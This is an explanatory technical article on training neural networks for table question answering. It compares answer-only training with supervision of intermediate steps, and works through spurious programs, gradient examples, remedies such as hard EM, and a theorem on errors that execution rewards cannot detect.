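# Supervising intermediate steps or only final answers when neural networks reason over structured data

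## Answering questions from tables, and two ways to train for it

In table question answering, a system receives a table and a question in ordinary language, and uses the table to answer with a value or a list of values. Much of the world's recorded information is in spreadsheets, statistical reports and relational databases, and many people who need data from a database cannot write SQL, the standard language for querying one. Neural networks that read tables date from about 2015. Language models now do much of the same work by writing SQL.

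Developers can train such a system in two ways. In answer-only training, also called weak or outcome supervision, each example contains only a question, a table and the correct answer. Intermediate supervision adds labels or scores for the choices made on the way to the answer, such as which column to read and what to do with the numbers in it. The extra labels take time and money to produce, and how much they help has varied with the model, the data and the form of the labels.

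*Compositional Semantic Parsing on Semi-Structured Tables* (Pasupat and Liang, 2015) defined the task in the form that much later work follows. The training set consists of (question, table, answer) triples, and the test questions concern tables that never appear in training. A model therefore has to work out where to look from the header and the question, because it cannot rely on having memorised what a particular column means.

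### From question to answer

A small invented table will serve as the running example.

| Player | Goals | Assists |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | 5 |
| Ben | 4 | 2 |
| Cleo | 7 | |

To answer "How many goals did Ana and Ben score together?" from a table, a person finds the Goals column and the rows for Ana and Ben, reads off 3 and 4, and adds them to get 7. In *Adversarial TableQA*, Cho, Amplayo and colleagues (2018) break this work into selection (find the rows that meet the conditions), projection (take the cells where those rows meet a column) and aggregation (apply an operation to the cells). The cells used in the computation are the operands, here 3 and 4, and the operation is the operator, here a sum. Together they make up a program, a complete set of instructions that a computer can execute to get the answer. An SQL query is also a program.

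A model can make a mistake in the chain and still get the right answer. Ana's and Ben's assists also add up to 7, and Cleo scored 7 goals, so a model could reach 7 from either of these instead. A program that gives the right answer for the wrong reason is called spurious.

Real tables make each choice harder. *HiTab* (Cheng, Dong and colleagues, 2021) studies statistical tables with headers on several levels. To find one percentage in its example, a table of graduate students' funding, a reader must combine two headers along the top ("Master's", "Percent") with two down the side ("All full-time", "Self-support"). Such tables also mix totals and shares with raw counts, often without marking them, so a careless sum counts the same students twice.

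### Four kinds of model

*Neural Enquirer* (Yin, Lu and colleagues, 2015) executes the query inside a neural network. It turns the question and every table cell into vectors and passes them through five layers, called executors. Each executor except the last assigns attention weights to the columns (numbers that sum to one and set how much of each column it reads), then computes a vector for every row and one for the whole table, which the next executor takes as input. The last executor gives each cell a probability of being the answer. Five layers suit the hardest questions in the paper's test, such as which country hosted the longest Olympic Games before those in Athens, where the network must find Athens, read its year, keep the earlier Games, compare durations and read off a country. The network never writes a readable program, and the attention weights are the main trace of its steps.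 It also cannot add numbers, because it answers by pointing to a single cell.

Cell selectors mark the operands and name an operator. *TAPAS* (Herzig, Nowak and colleagues, 2020) extended BERT, a language model trained to fill in masked words, to read the question and the flattened table as one sequence. One output layer gives each cell a probability, and the model keeps the cells above 0.5 within a single column. Another picks an operator from count, sum, average and none. For the example, the right output is the cells holding 3 and 4 with the operator sum, which a person can check at a glance. However, TAPAS can express only a narrow range of programs. It cannot handle a question that needs one aggregation inside another, such as how many actors have an average rating above 4.

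Program generators write a program in a formal language, and an ordinary interpreter runs it. A correct program for the example is `SELECT SUM(Goals) FROM players WHERE Player IN ('Ana', 'Ben')`. Pasupat and Liang's parser, which is not a neural network, builds many candidate programs from a grammar and ranks them. Training raises the combined probability of all candidates that produce the correct answer, however they reach it. *Seq2SQL* (Zhong, Xiong and Socher, 2017) used a neural network with separate parts for the operator, the column to return and the conditions on the rows.

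General-purpose language models also write SQL, or write out their reasoning in words before they answer. They need no special architecture for tables, since the prompt can include the question and a description of the database. In *Can LLM Already Serve as A Database Interface?*, Li, Hui and colleagues (2023) tried both common ways of using these models. They fine-tuned T5 models on pairs of questions and queries, and they prompted GPT-4 and other models of the time without further training.

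### The training objective

A single formula covers both ways of training:

L = L_answer + α·L_step

L_answer grows with the error in the final answer. L_step is an auxiliary loss that penalises wrong intermediate choices, and α sets its weight. Setting α = 0 gives answer-only training. Yin and colleagues used an objective of this form with α = 0.2. Their step term rewards each executor for putting its attention weight on the column its operation needs, so their labels are column names, one per layer.

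To see what each term measures in the example, take a cell selector that has already chosen the operator sum. Gradient descent needs a quantity that changes smoothly, so in training the selector multiplies each cell's value by the cell's probability p and adds up the products, instead of picking cells outright. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.9 to some of the five filled number cells and 0.1 to the rest. Let L_answer be the squared error of the predicted sum, and let L_step be the usual log loss on the cells: −ln p for a labelled operand and −ln(1 − p) for any other cell.

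| Cells the model favours | Predicted sum | L_answer | L_step | L with α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goals of Ana and Ben | 7.7 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Assists of Ana and Ben | 7.7 | 0.49 | 9.32 | 2.35 |
| Goals of Cleo | 7.7 | 0.49 | 7.12 | 1.91 |

The answer term and its gradient with respect to the cell probabilities are the same in all three rows. Because 7.7 is slightly too high, the answer term lowers every cell's probability in proportion to the cell's value, whether the cell is right or wrong. Only the step term distinguishes the rows, by raising the probabilities of Ana's and Ben's goals and lowering the others.

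Published systems differ in how they define and combine the loss terms. Cho and colleagues give the two terms equal weight, but first take the logarithm of the squared error, because errors in raw numbers were far larger than the cell loss. Herzig and colleagues use a loss that grows only linearly for large errors, and they drop a training example when its loss passes a cutoff. The main term can also be a loss on a labelled program. *On the Potential of Lexico-logical Alignments for Semantic Parsing to SQL Queries* (Shi, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) adds two weighted terms to a loss on each token of a reference SQL query. The added terms use finer labels, which link words in the question to columns and to parts of the query.

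### What people can label, and what it costs

Annotators can label any part of the reasoning: the column, the operands, the operator, the whole program, or the match between a phrase such as "how many" and the SQL function COUNT. The published annotation costs are hard to compare because they cover different amounts of work.

Final answers take the least skill to annotate. For their dataset, WikiTableQuestions, Pasupat and Liang paid crowd workers to write questions about Wikipedia tables and other workers to answer them. They kept only the questions for which at least two workers agreed on the answer, about 69% of the total.

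Marking cells should not be much harder. Cho and colleagues argue that anyone who understands the question can mark the operands, and Herzig and colleagues say non-experts can label cells and operators. For Wikipedia tables, both groups derived their labels from existing SQL queries and did not time anyone marking cells. Cho and colleagues ran each query with its aggregation function removed, so that a query for a sum returned the cells to be summed. Cheng and colleagues paid 18 students and graduates to link phrases to cells and write spreadsheet formulas. They worked 2,400 hours at $7.80 an hour, or about 13 minutes and $1.75 for each of 10,672 questions. Those hours also included extracting sentences from reports, revising them and turning them into questions.

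Shi and colleagues measured how long two expert annotators took to write SQL queries for existing questions in WikiTableQuestions. A query took 33.9 seconds on average, and aligning it with the words of the question took another 15.0 seconds. At that pace, writing all 11,468 of their queries would take about 108 hours, not counting alignment or checking. In a pilot, the two experts accepted each other's queries in 70.4% of cases at first and in 94.5% after discussion. Nearly a fifth of the questions got no query, some because SQL could not express them and some because they had no single correct answer.

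Building everything from scratch is more expensive. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2018) report that 11 students spent about 1,000 hours on the databases, questions, queries and reviews for *Spider*, or about six minutes per question. Li and colleagues spent $97,654 on BIRD, about $7.66 per question. Two annotators independently wrote a query for each BIRD question, and experts settled the cases where the results differed.

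Some program labels cost almost nothing to collect. For WikiSQL, Zhong and colleagues generated random SQL queries, turned them into stilted questions using templates, and paid crowd workers only to rephrase the questions and check the rephrased versions, so every question came with its program. Cho and colleagues object that such questions follow whatever query the generator produced, whereas a real question starts from something a person wants to know.

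Labels take even less effort to produce when an algorithm generates them. Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2022), in *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark*, generated their whole dataset in about an hour by running 30 textbook algorithms on random inputs and recording each algorithm's states as it worked, which they call hints. When insertion sort works on the list 5, 2, 4, 3, 1, the hints track how far the scan has come and where the current element belongs, while the list becomes 2, 5, 4, 3, 1, then 2, 4, 5, 3, 1, and so on. Only the hints distinguish insertion sort from bubble sort, because every correct sorting algorithm returns the same sorted list.

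### Learning from rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a model on scores for its own attempts. The model samples an attempt, such as an SQL query, a database executes it, and a rule converts the result into a numerical reward. Zhong and colleagues gave −2 for a query that would not run, −1 for a wrong result and +1 for the right one. Training with a policy gradient then raises the probability of the tokens in an attempt with a positive reward and lowers it for a negative one, in proportion to the reward. Zhong and colleagues chose this method because the conditions in a query can appear in any order, and a token-by-token loss penalises a correct query whose order differs from the reference. A raw reward does not show whether an attempt was good for that particular question. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method for language models, addresses this by sampling a group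 of attempts at the same question and computing an advantage for each, A_i = (r_i − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r), where r_i is the reward of attempt i. If four attempts at the Ana and Ben question receive rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, their advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If all four receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. An outcome reward scores only the final answer or the executed query. A step reward scores an intermediate choice. For example, Cheng and colleagues added 0.2 to a program's reward for each of its choices (headers, data region, operator) that matched the annotation.

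### Datasets and measures

Six datasets carry most of the evidence. They differ in how much of the path to the answer they label.

| Dataset | Built by | Contents | Step labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiTableQuestions | Pasupat and Liang | 22,033 questions on 2,108 Wikipedia tables | None; Shi and colleagues later added SQL and word alignments for 11,276 questions |
| WikiSQL | Zhong and colleagues | 80,654 questions on 24,241 Wikipedia tables (later papers count 26,521) | A simple SQL query for each question |
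| HiTab | Cheng and colleagues | 10,672 questions on 3,597 tables, nearly all hierarchical | Linked cells, and formulas for most questions |
| Spider | Yu and colleagues | 10,181 questions on 200 databases with several tables each | SQL, including joins and nested queries |
| BIRD | Li and colleagues | 12,751 questions on 95 large databases, 33.4 GB in all | SQL, plus notes on the outside knowledge a question needs |
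| CLRS | Veličković and colleagues | Runs of 30 classical algorithms | Hints throughout each run |

Answer accuracy is the share of questions for which the final answer is correct. Operand accuracy is the share for which the model selects exactly the right set of cells, so one missing or surplus cell counts as a failure. A model that adds Ana's and Ben's assists passes on the first measure and fails on the second. Cheng and colleagues report answer accuracy under the name "execution accuracy", a term that more often refers to generated queries. In that sense it is the share of queries whose result matches the result of the reference query:

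EX = (1/N) · Σ 1[V_n = V̂_n]

Here N is the number of questions, V_n is the result of the reference query for question n, V̂_n is the result of the generated query, and the bracket is 1 if the two results match and 0 otherwise. Zhong and colleagues point out that a wrong query can return the right result by coincidence, for example by counting the entries in the wrong column when both columns have the same count. They therefore also report how often the generated query is identical to the reference. This second measure undercounts correct queries, because a correct query can be written in a different form from the reference.

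## What answers alone teach, and the errors they miss

In answer-only training, the program behind each answer is hidden. A training example gives a question and table x and an answer y, and the model spreads its probability over all the programs z that it could write. Several of them may return y, so the probability of a correct answer is a sum:

P = Σ p(z | x), over every program z that returns y

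Training minimises the loss L = −ln P, an objective called maximum marginal likelihood, which Pasupat and Liang used to train their parser. The loss is zero whenever all the probability lies on programs that return y, however they compute it.

### How a wrong program takes over

Suppose that early in training, a model gives a probability of 0.1 to the correct sum for the Ana and Ben question, 0.3 to the sum of their assists, and 0.1 to a lookup of Cleo's goals. All three programs return 7. Programs with wrong answers share the other 0.5, so P = 0.5 and the loss is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69.

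A softmax produces these probabilities from one score per program, the program's logit. Gradient descent moves each logit in proportion to the negative gradient of the loss, which works out as follows:

push on program i = p_i / P − p_i if the program returns y, and −p_i if it does not

| Program | Answer | Probability | Push on its logit | Probability after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of Ana's and Ben's goals | 7 | 0.1 | +0.1 | 0.119 |
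| Sum of their assists | 7 | 0.3 | +0.3 | 0.436 |
| Cleo's goals | 7 | 0.1 | +0.1 | 0.119 |
| All other programs, taken as one | not 7 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.326 |

The spurious program, which sums assists, gets three times as large a push as the correct program, only because it was three times as likely to begin with. If each push is added to the logit in full, one step cuts the loss from 0.69 to 0.40. The correct program becomes slightly more likely, but the odds favoring the sum of assists over it rise from 3:1 to about 3.7:1.

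More training makes this worse. In *Towards Unbiased Exploration in Partial Label Learning*, Zombori, Rissaki and colleagues (2023) proved a "winner-take-all" theorem, which shows that for the simplest softmax model and a single training example, gradient descent on this loss ends with all the probability on whichever acceptable output was most likely at the start. In the example, that output is the sum of assists, so training would end with zero loss and the wrong program. *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) points out that an output may start out most likely only because of random initialisation.

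Reinforcement learning has the same bias. *From Language to Programs* (Guu, Pasupat and colleagues, 2017) showed that if a program earns 1 for the right answer and 0 for any other, the expected reward is P. Maximising P instead of ln P multiplies every push by P, so the pushes on the three programs that return 7 shrink to 0.05, 0.15 and 0.05, in the same ratio as before. *Policy Shaping and Generalized Update Equations for Semantic Parsing from Denotations* (2018) describes another common objective, maximum margin reward, which takes the highest-scoring program with the right answer as its reference. In this example, that program would again be the sum of assists.

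Guu and colleagues worked with SCONE, a dataset of instructions for rearranging objects, such as people in coloured hats and shirts. They found an average of at least 1,600 programs per example that led to the right final arrangement, almost none of which matched the meaning of the instructions. Real systems cannot list every program, so they usually use beam search, which builds programs piece by piece and keeps only the most probable partial ones. If the correct program is improbable, it drops out of the search, and training does not make it more probable. Short programs also start with an advantage, because each extra choice multiplies a program's probability by a fraction.

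One of their training examples asks for the man in the purple shirt and red hat to move to the right of another man. After ordinary training, the model gave a probability of 0.887 to a program that produced the right arrangement by moving person 2 to position 2. But on new examples, the model referred to people only by their position, never by hat or shirt.

Other questions can correct such a mistake. On a table where the goals add up to 8 and the assists to 4, only the sum of goals gets credit. Guu and colleagues note that correct programs follow a pattern across examples, whereas spurious ones do not, so the training updates towards spurious programs may cancel out. But the correction can fail even when only one output fits all the data. Zombori and colleagues built a toy problem with two training examples for the same input. One accepted outputs A or B and the other accepted A or C, so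 only A satisfied both. They initialised the network to favour B and C. With 10 possible outputs, training missed A in 6 of 30 runs. With 100 possible outputs, it missed A in all 10 runs.

### Remedies that need no step labels

One remedy is to share the push more evenly. Guu and colleagues weighted each program that returns the right answer by its probability raised to a power β. β = 1 gives the ordinary objective, and β = 0 weights all of these programs equally. With β = 0, the pushes in the example become 0.23 for the correct sum, 0.03 for the sum of assists and 0.23 for Cleo's goals. Their full method, which also added random choices to the beam search, raised accuracy on sequences of five instructions from 32.5% to 46.2% in the part of SCONE with the most complex programs, and by about five points in each of the other two parts. In one part, however, β = 0 cut accuracy from 34.3% to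 23.5%.

Zombori and colleagues proposed a different loss for the same purpose:

L = ln(1 − P) − (1/k) Σ ln p_i, over the k acceptable outputs

For the simplest softmax model, this loss pushes every acceptable logit up by the same amount, 1/k. In the example, it pushes each of the three programs' logits up by one third, so their probabilities stay in the ratio 1:3:1 while those of the wrong answers shrink. The loss does not favour the correct program, but it keeps that program available until another question can distinguish it from the other two. In the toy problem with 100 outputs, training with this loss reliably found A.

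Min, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *A Discrete Hard EM Approach for Weakly Supervised Question Answering*, trained on only one candidate program per question at each update. Expectation–maximisation (EM) alternates between estimating a hidden variable, here the correct program, and fitting the model to that estimate. The "hard" version uses a single value as the estimate. Before training, Min and colleagues listed the simple SQL queries that returned the right answer to each WikiSQL question, an average of 346 per question with a median of 5. At each update, the method treats the query with the highest probability under the current model as the label. The loss is therefore −ln of the largest probability in the list instead of −ln of the sum of the probabilities.

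For the Ana and Ben question alone, hard EM would make things worse, because it would choose the sum of assists, push it up by 0.7 and push the correct sum down by 0.1. It needs other questions to make the right kind of program the most likely. On WikiSQL they evidently did, because test accuracy rose from 70.5% with the summed loss to 83.9% with hard EM. The same parser reached 86.2% when trained on the SQL queries. Min and colleagues found that the model's query exactly matched the annotated one for 88.5% of the 7,110 development questions it answered correctly. The rest included some spurious queries, as well as correct queries in another form and cases in which the annotated query was wrong.

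Hard EM did much worse when each question had many candidates. In *A Mutual Information Maximization Approach for the Spurious Solution Problem*, Shao, Shang and colleagues (2021) trained on the 10,000 WikiSQL questions with the longest candidate lists, which averaged about 1,555 queries each. With hard EM, fewer than 14% of the model's queries matched the annotated ones. In their method, a second model learns to reconstruct the question from a query, and the main model trains on the candidate from which the question is easiest to reconstruct. For example, "How many goals did Ana and Ben score together?" should be easier to reconstruct from a sum of the Goals column than from a sum of the Assists column.

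On the same hard training set, this method produced the annotated query for 45.6% of test questions and the right answer for 68.4%. When Shao and colleagues replaced the second model with a small one that had no pre-training, the share of matching queries fell to 24.9%, but answer accuracy fell only to 67.5%. WikiSQL queries are so simple in form that harmless rewording is unlikely to explain most of the drop in matching queries. Two models can therefore have almost equal answer accuracy while one writes far fewer correct queries. A manual check found a similar problem on DROP, a dataset whose questions about paragraphs often require arithmetic. The researchers took 50 questions that models trained by three methods had all answered correctly, but with different solutions. The solution was correct in 58% of cases for the reconstruction method, 30% for a variant of hard EM that trains only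 on confident guesses, and 10% for plain hard EM.

A model can also compare its programs for related questions. In the example table, Ben and Cleo have 11 goals together but only 2 assists. Summing assists gives the wrong answer to that question, so a model that treats "goals" and "score together" alike in both questions should prefer the sum of goals for Ana and Ben as well. Gupta, Singh and Gardner (2021), in *Enforcing Consistency in Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing*, turned this idea into a reward and tested it on NLVR, a dataset of true-or-false statements about pictures of coloured shapes. Many wrong programs return "true" by luck, so each statement comes with four pictures, and the stricter of the two usual measures is the share of statements the model judges correctly for all four.

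Their method pairs statements that share a phrase, such as "a yellow object above a black object". The parser's attention weights link each piece of a program to words in the statement. The method takes the pieces linked to the shared phrase in both programs and scores their overlap from 0 to 1. The right program for the related statement is unknown, so the method averages the overlap over that statement's likely programs that give the right answers, then adds the result to the ordinary reward.

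Gupta and colleagues also redesigned the programming language. In the old one, "items of at least two different colors" became one function in a statement about the whole picture and another in a statement about a box, so even the correct programs did not overlap. Most of the gain came from the new language, which by itself raised the four-picture score on the public test set from 61.3% to 69.6%. The reward added 1.4 points. In later experiments with a wider program search, the reward did not help. The method also needed some domain knowledge, since the researchers picked out about ten groups of equivalent phrases by hand.

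Those later experiments come from *Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing with Execution-based Spurious Program Filtering* (Lee, Kim and Jung, 2023). Its filter takes the programs that return the right answer, runs them on other pictures or tables, and removes those whose results differ too much from the majority. For NLVR, it uses about 80 pictures that belong to similarly worded statements. A program for one table will not usually run on another, so for WikiTableQuestions the filter first swaps the column names and cell values in each program for others of the same type. It makes the same swaps in every program, so "Wins" might become "Silver" in all of them.

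The filter raised the four-picture score on NLVR from 74.0% to 75.2%. On WikiTableQuestions, the researchers' own copy of the base parser scored 44.4% on the test set without the filter and 44.8% with it, and accuracy on the development set did not change. Lee and colleagues checked 30 NLVR examples by hand and found that more than 99% of the programs the filter removed were spurious, but that it missed 60% of the spurious programs. A stricter threshold caught 82% of them, but the final parser was worse, perhaps because the filter then discarded too many good programs early in training.

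A majority vote also fails when the majority is wrong. For the statement "There are 2 black blocks", the filter kept a program that checks for at least two black blocks and rejected the correct one, which checks for exactly two. The three programs for Ana and Ben would usually return three different numbers on another table, leaving no majority. Weighting the votes by the model's probabilities would favour the sum of assists, and such weighting lowered the score on NLVR.

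### Errors that never change the answer

Running a wrong program on other tables can expose it only if the result differs on at least one of them, as a sum of assists usually does. Other mistakes never change the result. Nair, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Blindness*, give the example of a database query that counts female students. The correct query reads only the student table. A model might also join that table to the enrolment and course tables, combining their matching rows, and still get the same count. An execution reward is 1 when the result matches that of the reference query and 0 otherwise, so both queries receive 1. The same holds for a query with a needless subquery, or one that filters on the wrong column when that column happens to contain the right value.

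Nair and colleagues define the sensitivity of a reward R to a type of error e as the gap between two average rewards:

S(R, e) = | E[R | the query contains e] − E[R | the query does not contain e] |

Their Reward Blindness theorem concerns policy-gradient training in which the advantage is the reward minus the average reward. If S(R, e) = 0, queries with the error and queries without it earn the same average reward, so the advantage averages zero in both groups. The expected update then does not systematically encourage or discourage the error. The proof splits the policy gradient into one part for each group. In each part, the change in a query's log-probability is multiplied by the advantage, which averages zero.

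The simplest case makes the result easy to check. Suppose that a model makes the error with probability p, independently of everything else in the query, and that a logit s controls p. The gradient of the expected reward with respect to s is

p(1 − p) · (E[R | error] − E[R | no error])

which is zero when the sensitivity is zero. Without that independence, the error rate can still move as a side effect. A language model uses the same weights to write joins and filters, so training that improves its filters may also change its joins, for better or worse. The theorem allows for such side effects, but gives no reason to expect them to remove the error.

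Nair and colleagues illustrated the theorem with a simulation of GRPO. The simulated model consisted of two error probabilities, which started at 0.3 for a predicate error (a wrong filter condition) and 0.2 for a join error. Predicate errors changed the result 90% of the time, and in one set of runs, join errors never changed it. After 2,000 training steps with an execution reward in those runs, the join-error rate was still 0.20, while the predicate-error rate had fallen to 0.004.

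In another set of runs, 30% of join errors changed the result. The researchers compared the execution reward with one that gave half its weight to detectors for the two kinds of error.

| Join errors that change the result | Reward | Join-error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Execution only | 0.20 after 2,000 steps |
| 30% | Execution only | 0.054 after 500 steps |
| 30% | Execution plus unreliable detectors | 0.033 after 500 steps |
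| 30% | Execution plus perfect detectors | 0.021 after 500 steps |

An execution reward can therefore reduce an error that only occasionally changes the result, though more slowly than a reward that targets the error directly. The unreliable detectors still helped, even though they wrongly flagged 20% of the queries without an error and missed 10% of those with one.

The simulation confirms the algebra, but it made the two errors independent by design, and Nair and colleagues did not train a language model. Their evidence from real queries is a set of published error counts for four systems that prompt Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, to answer questions from BIRD. An automatic detector flagged needlessly complicated joins in 5.1% to 11.9% of the queries. About 45% of the most accurate system's flagged queries still returned the right result, though some of those may be false alarms, since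 BIRD has no labels for the true errors. The counts suggest that such joins are fairly common, but they do not measure the effect of training with an execution reward, because none of the four systems learned its behaviour from one.

### When a right answer is enough

A developer can reasonably ignore the steps behind a right answer when the user has a single question about a table that will never change. The same is true when the possible programs differ only in speed and return the same result on any possible data. Zombori and colleagues use the term disjunctive supervision for tasks in which any acceptable output will do, and distinguish them from tasks with one true output that the labels do not identify.

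A task can easily move from one category to the other when the data changes. In one of their examples of disjunctive supervision, a table of people lists Alice and Bob, both authors in group 1. The rules "everyone in the table is an author" and "everyone in group 1 is an author" are equally acceptable until someone from group 2 joins the table. Likewise, if Ana scores once more, the correct query for the running example returns 8, while the sum of assists and the lookup of Cleo's goals still return 7.

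In *Explaining Queries over Web Tables to Non-Experts*, Berant, Deutch and colleagues (2018) make the same argument for queries that people save and rerun, such as a daily average of the prices of the top five stocks. They also found an example in WikiTableQuestions that asks for the last year in which a football team played in the USL A-League. The answer is 2004. One candidate query takes the latest year with that league in the League column. Another takes the earliest year in which the team had its best result in a different competition, the Open Cup, which is also 2004. If the team had gone out of the 2004 cup one round sooner, the second query would return 2005.

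Even the redundant join in the student query may eventually produce a wrong answer. A join produces a row for every match, so an ordinary count would include a student twice once she enrolled in a second course. The theorem applies both to errors that can never change a result and to errors that have not changed one yet, because the reward depends only on results from the training databases.

Testing on unfamiliar tables can expose some of these errors. A model that had learned to add up assists would do badly on most new tables, which is one reason WikiTableQuestions keeps its test tables separate. Altering a table and asking the same question again is a more direct check, and Cho and colleagues ran tests of this kind on their own model. But a benchmark score is an average over many questions, so a user cannot tell from it whether the query behind one particular answer will still give the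 right answer after the data is next updated.

A model trained only on answers can also produce fewer correct queries than one trained on the same questions with correct queries as labels. Berant and colleagues showed crowd workers up to seven candidate queries for each question, described in plain English with the relevant cells highlighted, and asked them to mark the correct ones. They then trained a parser on 1,650 questions, using either the answers or the marked queries as labels. They measured how often the parser's top query correctly translated the question, rather than just returning the right answer. Using the marked queries raised this figure from 41.8% to 49.8%. When the 1,650 questions were part of a training set of 11,000, the gain shrank to 2.1 points.

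There is still a good case for training on answers. They are cheap to collect, so developers can build much larger datasets. The loss in accuracy can also be small. On WikiSQL, the question-reconstruction method of Shao and colleagues reached 85.6% without annotated queries, against 86.2% for the same parser trained with them. Answer-only training also does not penalise a correct query for differing from the annotator's, or teach the model to copy an annotator's mistakes, such as the faulty queries that Min and colleagues found in WikiSQL.

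Developers can also ask for more answers instead of steps. A later paper by Pasupat and Liang, *Inferring Logical Forms from Denotations* (2016), did this. According to Lee and colleagues, it used fictitious data on which the candidate programs disagreed, and people supplied the answers. For the running example, a copy of the table in which Ana has 4 goals would be enough, because the new answer, 8, rules out both the sum of assists and the lookup of Cleo's goals. More answers would not remove a redundant join that leaves every result unchanged.

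## How a loss on intermediate steps changes learning

With the answer as the only label, training on the Ana and Ben question favours the sum of assists over the sum of goals, because the sum of assists was more likely at the start. Suppose that an annotator adds a label that singles out the correct program. The loss gains a second term:

L = −ln P − α ln p(c)

As before, P is the total probability of the right answer and α is the weight of the step term. The new quantity, p(c), is the probability of the labelled program. Differentiating with respect to each program's logit gives three kinds of push:

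- on the correct program: p(c) · (1/P − 1 − α) + α
- on a spurious program s: p(s) · (1/P − 1 − α)
- on a program w with a wrong answer: −p(w) · (1 + α)

| Program | Probability | Push, α = 0 | Push, α = 0.2 | Push, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of Ana's and Ben's goals (labelled) | 0.1 | +0.10 | +0.28 | +1.00 |
| Sum of their assists | 0.3 | +0.30 | +0.24 | 0 |
| Cleo's goals | 0.1 | +0.10 | +0.08 | 0 |
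| All other programs, taken as one | 0.5 | −0.50 | −0.60 | −1.00 |

At α = 0.2, the correct program gets a slightly larger push than the sum of assists, although it is only a third as likely. One full step lowers the odds in favour of the sum of assists from 3:1 to about 2.9:1. Without the label, the same step raised them to 3.7:1.

The net push on a spurious program turns negative once P exceeds 1/(1 + α). The answer term pushes the program up by p(s) · (1/P − 1), which shrinks towards zero as the model gets the answer right more often. The label pushes it down by α · p(s), whatever the value of P. The two balance at P = 0.83 when α = 0.2, and at P = 0.5 when α = 1. The example starts at P = 0.5, so with α = 1 the spurious programs get no net push at the start.

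The sum of assists therefore gains probability for a while even with the label. At α = 0.2 with full steps, its probability peaks at about 0.48 on the third step, when P passes 0.83, and the correct program overtakes it on the seventh. With α below 1/6, the odds in favour of the sum of assists would rise on the first step. But in this simple softmax model, any positive α eventually leads to the correct program, because the pushes are all zero only when that program has all the probability.

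A label helps most when the correct program starts with a low probability. If p(c) were 0.001 and P still 0.5, the answer term would push the correct program up by only 0.001. The label's push is α · (1 − p(c)), or about 0.2 at α = 0.2. With a label, training also doesn't need a beam search, which could drop the correct program.

When a question's step label is correct and covers the whole program, the answer term adds little and even favours the spurious programs. It is useful for questions without step labels and for the parts of a computation that the labels don't cover.

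### A shorter path to the early steps

Step labels have another effect in networks that compute an answer through several layers. Neural Enquirer, the network by Yin and colleagues that passes a table through five executors, is a good example. In each row, an executor reads a weighted average of the cells:

r = Σ w_n · e_n, over the columns n

Here e_n is the vector for the cell in column n and w_n is the attention weight of that column. The weights depend on the column names, the question and the previous executor's summary of the table, but not on the cell values, so they are the same for every row. A small network then combines r with the question and the previous executor's results into a new vector for the row. The new summary of the table is the maximum of these row vectors at each position.

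With answer-only training, the error signal must pass back through the four later executors to reach the first. By the chain rule, each multiplies the signal by its own derivatives. If each halved it, the first executor would receive a sixteenth of the original signal. The signal's direction is also unreliable early in training. If the first executor starts to read the right column while the later ones still process it incorrectly, the answer may not improve, in which case training won't reinforce the change.

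The step-by-step loss gives each executor a signal of its own:

L = −ln p(answer) − α Σ ln w_l(k_l), over the executors l

In this formula, k_l is the column that executor l should read, and α is 0.2. The push on the logit of the labelled column is α · (1 − w). If an executor starts with equal weights on ten columns, that push is 0.18, whether the executor is the first or the fourth and whatever the later executors do.

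Yin and colleagues tested both kinds of training on generated tables about the Olympic Games, each with ten rows and ten columns. They produced the questions from templates, so they knew which column each step needed. The test set had 5,000 questions of each of four types, and none of them appeared in the training set.

| Question type | 25,000 examples, answers only | 25,000, with step labels | 100,000, answers only | 100,000, with step labels |
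|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple lookup | 96.2% | 99.7% | 99.3% | 100.0% |
| Largest or smallest value | 98.9% | 99.5% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| Filter, then largest or smallest | 80.4% | 94.3% | 98.5% | 99.8% |
| Nested | 60.5% | 92.1% | 64.7% | 99.7% |
| Overall | 84.0% | 96.4% | 90.6% | 99.9% |

Simple lookups left little room for improvement. For questions that combine a filter with a largest or smallest value, four times as much data helped more than step labels did. Step labels helped more on nested questions, such as the one about the longest Games before those in Athens, which needs all five executors. Adding step labels to the original 25,000 examples raised accuracy on nested questions by 31.6 points, while using four times as much data raised it by only 4.2.

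The attention weights show where answer-only training fell short. On a question that needs three steps, the last three executors read sensible columns, but the first two did nothing recognisable. On the Athens question, which the network answered correctly, the last three again read the right columns, but the weights of the first two were hard to interpret. With step labels, every executor put a weight of 1.0 on the right column.

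Yin and colleagues suggest that the error signal had faded by the time it reached the first two executors. That fits the results, but they did not measure the gradients. The step labels also supplied information about the correct columns that the final answers did not. The first two executors may also have had too little training, because each executor has its own weights, and if shorter questions use only the last three, then only nested questions train the first two. The test was a best case for step labels, because the labels were perfect and the questions came from a few templates.

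### Choices on the path, and side outputs

A label on an intermediate step directly improves the answer only if the answer depends on that step. A program generator's answer depends on its steps because the interpreter executes the program with exactly the columns, conditions and operator that the model wrote. A cell selector's answer also depends on its steps if it is computed from the cells the model marks. For example, if the model marks cells containing 3 and 4 and chooses a sum, the answer has to be 7.

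A network can also predict the operands as a side output. For example, an encoder can read the question and the table and feed two separate output layers, one that produces the answer and one that marks the operands. The step loss trains the encoder and the marking layer but sends no gradient to the answer layer. After training, the network could mark 3 and 4 correctly and still answer 8.

Training a side output to mark the relevant cells can still help. To mark the right cells, the encoder must learn that "goals" in the question refers to the Goals column, and the answer layer may use what the encoder has learned. Any gain probably comes from this shared representation, especially when there are few training examples. But better marking does not guarantee better answers, and the marked cells did not necessarily produce the answer.

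When the answer does depend on the labelled choices, their error rates put a limit on its error rate. In *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022), this takes the form of a lemma about networks that write out their steps one after another:

probability of a wrong answer ≤ sum of the error probabilities of all steps, including the last

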